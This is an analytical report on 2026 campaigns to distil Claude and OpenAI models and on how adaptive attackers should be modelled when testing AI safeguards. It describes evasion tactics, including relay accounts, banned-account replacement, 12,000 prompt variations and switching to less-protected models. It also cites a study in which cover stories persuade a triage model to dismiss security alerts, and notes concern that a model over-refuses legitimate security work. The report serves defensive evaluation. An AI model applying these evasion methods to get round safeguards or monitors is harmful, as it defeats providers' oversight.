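A company that can't get vetted access to the strongest models can still try to copy the public ones. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale, and described how those companies reacted to the providers' defences. Almost all the evidence comes from the accusers, but it concerns controls in daily use and attackers with real budgets, so it is a useful check on the laboratory results.

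### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies reached Claude through relays, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request could look harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

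Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, names seven companies and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
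| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. The totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The rise since February doesn't measure how much distillation grew, because Anthropic also got better at finding it.

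The other two companies are SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up its own relay through a shell company. Anthropic gives no number of exchanges for either.

All of these campaigns targeted models that anyone can use. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so as far as the company knew, this kind of attack had not yet tested its vetting.

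OpenAI's models came under attack at the same time. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. The campaign had begun by the first week of July. OpenAI linked it to users connected with Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the distillers reacted to

The accounts by Anthropic and the agencies contain seven reactions with a fairly clear trigger.

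| Trigger | Who reacted | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| New release | MiniMax | Moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours |
| Ban of a single account | Relays | Replaced the account |
| Ban of nearly 5,000 accounts | Alibaba | Quickly moved to a second pool of accounts |
| Blocked requests | An unnamed company | Tried over 12,000 variations, then used the successful ones in a larger attack |
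| Blocked requests on one model | Zhipu | Switched to models it considered less protected |
| Blocked route | Several companies | Switched automatically to another route |
| Suspected altered answers | Several companies | Tested the quality of the answers they received |

The last two come from the NSA, CISA and FBI, who describe them as general practice without giving cases.

Alibaba's quick move suggests that it already had the second pool of accounts when it lost the first. If so, the ban would have caused little delay. At the $5 per account used in earlier examples, 5,000 accounts would cost $25,000, or less than 0.02 cents for each of the 151 million exchanges.

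The 12,000 trial requests are a simple form of the search that bandit methods perform. Most failed, but if even one in 200 had succeeded, the company would have found 60 variations to build on. At the 1.4 cents per exchange from the earlier Grok example, the trial would have cost about $170. A high block rate therefore gives little protection against such a trial unless the provider also blocks the variations that succeeded. The provider has a chance to do so, since 12,000 different attempts at the same thing are easy to notice.

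The evidence linking most of these reactions to their trigger is timing. The evidence is stronger for Zhipu, which wanted Claude Fable's cyber skills but gave up on Fable after its safeguards weakened the attack. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then chose the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

The research on decomposition left open whether attackers' requests look like those of ordinary users. In the September cases, some of the requests did come from ordinary users. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days, while the customers believed that Moonshot's own Kimi model was answering. It saved at least some of the answers for training. DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests, and Xiaomi replayed requests it had saved. No monitor could have told from the wording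 of such a request that a competitor would collect the answer. Anthropic instead looks for irregular account activity and for metadata that ties requests to a relay, and then tries to work out which organisation is behind the relay.

### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company calls the evidence early. The estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

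*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, gives the most detailed account of these methods. On some newer models, API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the conversation that led to a piece of reasoning. Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to look for attempts to extract reasoning, and it tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

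Banning an account within two hours raises the attacker's cost per exchange. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 each. At that rate, an account that lasts two hours yields about 70 exchanges, so buying the account for $5 adds about 7 cents to the cost of each exchange.

On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If a blocked request costs as much as an answered one, a distiller who fails 99 times in 100 pays for 100 requests to get one success, while an average customer pays at most 0.1% more.

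However, the classifier may block developers who ask Claude to explain its steps, perhaps to check a calculation, far more often than the overall rate suggests, because they look more like distillers than other customers do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers can be charged for a wrongly blocked request even though the model never answers it. Anthropic also acknowledges that some developers have to change their programs because of the new limits on editing.

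### OpenAI's bans of whole networks

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes how the company protects individual requests and acts against coordinated campaigns. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract reasoning, and uses classifiers to check their outputs. Like Anthropic, OpenAI ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Extraction became far rarer in OpenAI's own test, but such a test doesn't measure how much real distillers still obtain.

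OpenAI bans entire networks of accounts because distillers replace banned accounts with new ones. It removes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this way, according to Xinzhiyuan's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. The stated aim is for distillers to get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost.

Banning a whole network of accounts also removes a distiller's spare accounts, but only those the provider has linked to the network. Alibaba's second pool of accounts survived Anthropic's ban of the first. The number of bans is also a poor measure of success, because it can rise when detection improves or when distillers open more accounts. A distiller who can get accounts cheaply may not mind losing thousands.

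A mistake also does more harm when the ban is larger. If a provider wrongly links an honest company to a network, that company can lose all its accounts at once. Anthropic's 0.1% figure is for its classifier, not its bans.

One customer says this kind of mistake nearly happened to them. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous Hacker News post from 24 November. Anthropic had allegedly given the writer's company 24 hours to prove that it was not distilling Claude. The writer said the company trained no models at all, and suspected that its automated tests, which run whenever somebody changes its AI settings, had caused the accusation. Nothing about the case is proven. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later. But the mistake is plausible, because regular tests send many similar requests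 and a company can't easily prove that it is not training a model.

Hiding a model's reasoning has a drawback even when nobody makes a mistake. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what an agent is doing, but says it is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. A customer who sees less of it may not notice a failing agent until the agent has done damage.

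### Training on exact reasoning or on summaries

Both companies cite experiments on student models to justify hiding the exact reasoning. Anthropic trained students on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for a model to fix. The student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. That is a substantial loss, but a distiller might still reach 71.8% without extracting any hidden reasoning. The published comparison leaves out the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much of the 71.8% came from distillation.

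OpenAI trained two student models from the same base model, one on exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary customer sees, which is a summary of the reasoning and the final answer. The training material was coding and defensive security work, and OpenAI then tested both models on cybersecurity.

| Stage | Better student |
|---|---|
| After training on the examples | Exact reasoning, in general |
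| After light reinforcement learning, largest budget for reasoning | Exact reasoning |
| After light reinforcement learning, smaller budgets | Summaries, narrowly |

The budget is the amount of computing the student may spend on thinking before it answers. The result supports OpenAI's claim that exact reasoning is worth protecting, because someone looking for a serious software flaw would presumably let the model think as much as it needs. For everyday use with a smaller budget, summaries were good enough.

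It also fits Javaheri and colleagues' earlier finding that reinforcement learning can recover much of what a distillation defence takes away. OpenAI's second student apparently learned from the unexpanded summaries, so a distiller who expanded them first, as Javaheri and colleagues did, might close more of the gap.

OpenAI also concluded from the choice of training material that examples of defensive work taught the student model general skills that apply to attacks too. Anthropic likewise found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If both are right, distillers can copy dangerous abilities through harmless requests, which a filter for dangerous requests wouldn't block.

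### Whether less data means less copying

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figures could overstate a fall in extraction. Suppose distillers make 10 million exchanges and the provider detects 80% of them, or 8 million. In response to new defences, the distillers hide better and make only 4 million exchanges, of which the provider detects 20%, or 800,000. The provider would report a fall of 90%, although the true fall was 60%. The distillers in these campaigns had strong reasons to hide better, and Anthropic published its estimate within weeks of introducing some of the defences.

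The measure also covers only reasoning. A distiller who trains on final answers, or buys other people's conversations as SenseTime did, may extract no protected reasoning.

Some counts overstate the copying, because an exchange isn't the same as a training example and companies also used Claude to serve customers, write software and clean data. Zhipu made 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, mostly to clean material it had already collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls most distillation rather benign because developers often use many tokens to refine existing data into a few good training examples.

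Even an accurate count of tokens would not show how much ability distillers had copied. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its makers obtain and partly on the computing power available to train it. The first examples of a skill usually teach a student more than the last ones. A large campaign can also collect many exchanges even after a large cut. If the estimated fall applied to Alibaba's exchanges, a repeat of its three-month campaign would still yield between 1.5 million and 15 million, and the upper figure exceeds the total Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring considerable gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

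Distillers also keep the exchanges they have already collected, so a defence introduced in September doesn't remove those from May, though they lose value as newer models come out.

Delays at the accused companies are more direct evidence that the defences matter. Constantin summarises a Reuters report of 26 November in which a person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed the company's work. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and one of two sources partly blamed tougher safeguards. All of these sources are anonymous.

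If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be harder to tell how much is due to safeguards and how much to scarce computing power. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to supply Chinese AI companies with computing power above a set amount. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, and losing all of it could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

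### Who was behind the campaigns

Anthropic said it had attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. It relied on network addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same activity. It matched some of the data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. Evidence of this kind can be convincing, but Anthropic described it without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the conclusions.

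Some of the accounts that Alibaba used had also relayed requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider can't attribute every exchange on an account to the same company. When a company forwards its own customers' requests, a provider that looks only at the content of those requests may suspect the customers.

The agencies' list of companies mostly matches Anthropic's. Both include Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. The agencies also list StepFun, while Anthropic also lists Xiaomi and SenseTime. Some difference is expected because the agencies also considered attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

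The advisory gets at least one detail wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for a later version of V3. The error doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's specifics.

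There is also disagreement about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) covered the February accusations as part of a dispute over what is standard industry practice. AI companies routinely distil their own models, and Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate. It objects to the secrecy, the false accounts and the lack of permission. The agencies' list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence.

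A Reuters review independently found Chinese developers training smaller models on the outputs of American ones, according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026). The article adds that it remains uncertain how common this is and how much it matters. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions in November.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in these accusations, because they compete with the accused developers and support tighter export controls on chips. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for such controls. The companies' evidence may still be accurate, but it would be more persuasive if an independent party had examined it.

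### From one provider to the next

In October, Anthropic warned that attackers would turn to less protected models unless other companies built similar defences. Within two months, news outlets were reporting such a shift. The Reuters report of 26 November said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. In early December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to copy Google's latest models.

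*Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Neon, with patterns that resembled distillation. DeepMind began banning suspicious accounts and prepared further measures. Google had not commented publicly, and the report named no companies. The account of Google's response comes from two unnamed people, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) classes the story as a rumour.

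If the reports are accurate, stronger defences elsewhere are only one possible reason for the move. Google officially released Carbon and Neon on 2 December, and distillers had moved quickly to a new release before, when MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model without being forced to. Reuters' source mentioned both the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and the appeal of Google's and Meta's latest models. MiniMax was also already copying Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Zhipu's switch is better evidence of displacement, because Anthropic gives the reason for it and because Opus 4.6 was an older model, so its release can't explain the timing.

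Zhipu's case also shows that displacement can happen between models from the same company. A provider that protects only its newest model may push distillers to its older ones. When OpenAI announced its defences in November, it had installed them in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol but was still adding them to GPT-6 Astra.

A defence's overall effect depends on how much of the lost data distillers can replace. Suppose a distiller used to get 100 units of data from one provider and now gets only 10. If another provider supplies 80% of what is missing, the distiller gains 72 units and ends up with 82. The first provider can truthfully report a 90% fall, although the distiller has lost only 18% of its data.

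The replacement may also be worth less. Faisal reports that the gains from distilling Gemini have so far been limited. Interconnects argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven, because it can help a great deal with a skill that a company has not yet learned to train, while many models can do the routine work of processing data. A distiller can easily switch providers for routine work, but it loses more by switching if it wants a skill in which one provider is clearly ahead.

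The providers' incentives make displacement more likely. Distillers pay for what they use unless the cards are stolen. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing them. At the Grok prices mentioned earlier, each trillion tokens would bring in $2 million to $6 million. A competitor that doesn't block distillers can earn that money instead, and the damage from a copied model comes later and falls partly on others.

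Distillers would gain less by moving between providers if the providers shared information. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud companies and routing services compare what they know, and OpenAI plans to share its methods with other companies. Relays sell access to several companies' models, so if one provider linked a payment card or network address to a distiller, another might be able to close the distiller's account before it collected anything. But providers could also pass on wrong accusations, and an honest customer could lose access to every major provider at once.

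## What a test against an adaptive attacker must show

Anthropic's estimate that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data comes from live traffic. OpenAI also attacked its own models, and reported on 20 November 2026 that attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. How much protection a 0.2% success rate gives depends on who was attacking, how often they could try, and how the defence affected ordinary users.

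### What a percentage leaves out

The tourist office can report a low attack success rate without improving its monitor. As before, the monitor allows 10% of bare questions, 30% of questions with the quiz story and 80% of those with the visit story. It now also withholds the remaining number from any account that has the other two. In the table, success means getting all three numbers. Except where noted, the player uses a new account for each request and tries each number once.

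| What the report leaves out | Flattering test | Success per task | Fairer test | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the player knows and sees | Bare questions only | 0.1% | The player has learned that the visit story works best | 51% |
| Attempts | Bare questions, one per number | 0.1% | Bare questions, up to 20 per number | 68% |
| Identities | Visit story, one account | 0% | Visit story, three accounts | 51% |
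| Cost of a failure | Visit story, test ends at the first refusal | 51% | Visit story, player can keep buying $5 accounts | Almost 100%, for about $19 on average |
| How requests are grouped | Visit story, three accounts that the tester marks as one player's | 0% | The same accounts, unmarked | 51% |

A tester can easily make the grouping mistake. If the tester runs one attack at a time and gives the monitor the log of that attack, the requests are already grouped. In the live service, they would arrive mixed with other users' requests.

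The office could also stop every player by refusing to answer the tram question for anyone. If it then measured false blocks only on questions about restaurants and museums, it could report 0% attack success and 0% false blocks, even though no tourist could find out how to get to the harbour. The test has to include matched benign requests, such as tourists asking the tram question, to reveal this.

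Published figures often omit how often a model refuses defenders who ask for help similar to what attackers want. Fortune reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that Astra may also refuse legitimate security work. Without the refusal rate for defenders, readers cannot tell how much of the increase comes from better judgement and how much from general caution. 许 reports a false block rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifier, but also gives no separate rate for these defenders.

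### Attackers who get feedback

Other recent tests show how much an attacker gains from feedback. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a language model that decides which security alerts human analysts see. The attacker saw only the model's verdict and tried a new cover story after each failure. The model dismissed 22% of attack alerts on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts.

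*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) tested a system that limits what an AI agent may do when a web page or file contains hidden instructions. The system cut attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% on a benchmark whose attacks came from an autonomous program. It cut attack success to at most 1.4% on three other benchmarks, but those tests used a different model.

A weak test attacker can also make the wrong defence look best. *The Distillation Game* compared compute-heavy defences against distillation with a lighter one that combines the outputs of the protected model and a small stand-in for the distiller's model. The compute-heavy defences looked much stronger when the distiller trained on whatever it received. Most of that advantage disappeared when the distiller adapted, and the lighter defence left the reasoning more readable.

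Testers of language models have no automatic way to find the strongest attack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) explains that there are too many possible prompts to search directly, so attacks increasingly depend on people's ingenuity. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the testers' lack of skill as much as the strength of the control.

### OpenAI's extraction test

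*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes OpenAI's test. Six AI models acted as attackers with only the information an outside user has, and they changed their methods in response to the replies. The table gives their average success rates.

| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
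| Reasoning behind an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a much better test than replaying a fixed list of prompts. But both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Neither 日本時事新聞 nor Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports how many attempts each attacker had. An adaptive attacker has to send at least two requests, so the 0.2% probably refers to a series of requests. If each series had ten requests, someone who can send 10,000 requests gets 1,000 chances. If each series had 1,000 requests, the same person gets only 10 chances, and the result is far more reassuring.

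The two articles also don't say what counted as success. If an attacker had to recover the exact reasoning in full, the test would have counted recovering nine tenths of it as a failure, even though a distiller could still train on that much. Canale's study shows how much such choices can change a result. Its 56% leaves out 19 of the 46 attack alerts, because the model had dismissed those without any manipulation. If they are included, the model dismissed about 74% of the attacks.

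Averaging the success rates of six attackers can obscure how well the best one does. If five never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would be 0.2%, but a real attacker would use the sixth attacker's method.

日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's post gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests. Even that rate would leave out part of the burden on legitimate developers, because it would count only refusals. GPT-6.2 discards its reasoning if a program changes an earlier part of the conversation, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary to save space. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse.

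### What repetition does to a small number

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the retry formula gives a 1 − 0.998ⁿ chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts. The table also shows the result for the 0.9% rate.

| Attempts | At least one success at 0.2% | At least one success at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9% |
| 100 | 18% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 86% | More than 99.9% |

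A thousand attempts is not many for an organised group. In the summer campaign against OpenAI's models, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests on 24 and 25 July, according to 日本時事新聞. If each request had a 0.2% chance of success, about 32 would succeed, compared with 8,640 at 54%.

An attack success rate of 0.2% would be an excellent result for a control against distillation, because thirty-two pieces of reasoning are almost worthless as training data. It would be much less reassuring for a control that keeps people from getting help with a weapon, because an attacker seeking that help may need to succeed only once.

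In practice, attempts are rarely independent. When a control fails only on certain tasks or wordings, attempts tend to fail together, and repetition helps less than the formula predicts. In Canale's test, at least one of eight independent attempts with a 22% chance each would have succeeded 86% of the time, but the attacker succeeded only 56% of the time. Against Gemini 4, a stronger model, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt and in no additional cases after three more attempts, although the formula predicts success in about half. There were only 24 such cases, but evidently the attacker could talk the model out of some alerts easily and out of others hardly at all.

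A fixed rule, such as OpenAI's rule of discarding reasoning after an edit, should work as well on the thousandth attempt as on the first, unless the attacker finds a way around it. In the extreme case, a control might always fail on 0.2% of tasks and never on the rest, so repeating an attempt at the same task would gain nothing. An attacker who could choose among many tasks would then look for the ones where the control fails.

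Repetition helps more than the formula predicts when the attacker learns. An attacker who starts with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt and doubles it after every 100 attempts has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, compared with 45% for one who learns nothing. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the method until the provider blocks it. The company that tried 12,000 variations on Claude reused the ones that worked.

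Banning accounts can make repeated attempts expensive. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker needs 500 attempts on average. If the service closes each account after seven refusals, the attacker needs about 70 accounts, which cost $350 at $5 each. Customers and regulators would learn more from a provider that reported this cost than from one that reported only the 0.2% success rate.

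### When no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails only sets an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 attempts without a success put the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing a rate below 0.2% takes about 1,500 attempts without a success.

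An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts, so a control can pass 300 trials and still give almost no protection against a persistent attacker. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, a tester would need about 28,400 trials without a success. Automated attackers can run that many trials, but a team of human testers would struggle to.

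Canale also tested a complete alert system, in which a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and the model decides only on the rest. The adaptive attacker failed in all seven cases it targeted. With so few trials, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 35%.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. In the same study, without an adaptive attacker, Gemini 4 judged 25 attacks in three simulated networks and removed none of them from the analysts' queue. That puts the rate of removal below about 11%. In three new simulations, it removed 4 of 23, or 17%. Chance may explain part of the difference, but new conditions can also expose weaknesses that the original test missed, and a real attacker looks for such conditions.

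### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and how many attempts a test should give the attacker. In work on image classifiers, Athalye and others argued for generous assumptions about the attacker: "It is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially." They had found that an attacker who took the defence into account could break most proposed defences with little effort. On this view, the tester should know how the defence works and be able to query it freely, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail once the attacker learns more. Nasr and colleagues' success in breaking 12 defences supports this view.

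Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, quote Athalye's statement and argue that such assumptions have held back useful defences. One of their examples is a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a monitoring program. Even the limited-knowledge version assumed that the employee knew of 30% of a week's accesses, or about 24,700, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would know of 140. The attack also required inside knowledge of the monitoring program, which doctors and nurses would not normally have.

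Eykholt and colleagues also object that tests usually examine a model in isolation, without the passwords, logs and staff that protect it. An attacker who has to probe a model thousands of times is easy to notice, and a defender could react before the attack succeeds. This is a fair criticism of tests that leave out accounts and bans. But a monitor that looks for such probing must also be tested against an attacker who knows about it. Feng and colleagues defeated four such monitors by making the pictures they submitted just different enough from one another to avoid detection.

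Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about real conditions in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked 271 people working with AI in industry who could reach their models and data, and compared the answers with what research on six kinds of attack assumes. Research often assumed that attackers had more access than they do in practice, including too many queries for fooling or copying a model. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. However, all six kinds of attack were possible in some companies, and some attacks need few queries, so Grosse and colleagues still recommend defending against them.

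The survey provides less evidence about public AI services. Grosse and colleagues wanted people who build models or prepare data, so they didn't send it to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A company's internal model may receive no outside queries, but anyone with an account can query Claude or GPT. The campaigns of 2026 show that it is realistic to assume attackers can send those models thousands or even millions of requests, but not that the distillers knew how the safeguards worked internally.

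For a hosted model, it therefore makes sense to give the test attacker many requests, many accounts and full feedback, but no inside knowledge, if the aim is to estimate the present risk. A test with inside knowledge is still useful because employees leave, documents leak, and attackers can build imitations of a classifier from its decisions. The different kinds of test answer different questions:

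| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Replay of attacks that worked before | Has an update reopened an old weakness? |
| Adaptive attacker with an outsider's view and a stated budget | What would it cost an attacker like this to succeed now? |
| Adaptive attacker with full knowledge and ample queries | Does the protection depend on secrecy or on a shortage of attempts? |
| Matched benign requests | How many people with a legitimate need does the control refuse? |
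| Measurement in live use | How much are the attackers the provider can detect getting at present? |

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI recommends that other developers keep a record of successful attacks and retry them after every update. This takes little effort and catches careless mistakes, but an adaptive attacker will also try attacks that aren't in the record.

A control can be worth using even if it fails a test against an attacker with full knowledge of it. If an insider can get past it every time but an outsider needs $100,000 worth of accounts, it will stop most outsiders as long as the details stay secret and the price of accounts doesn't fall. The provider has to test it again if the details leak or the price falls.
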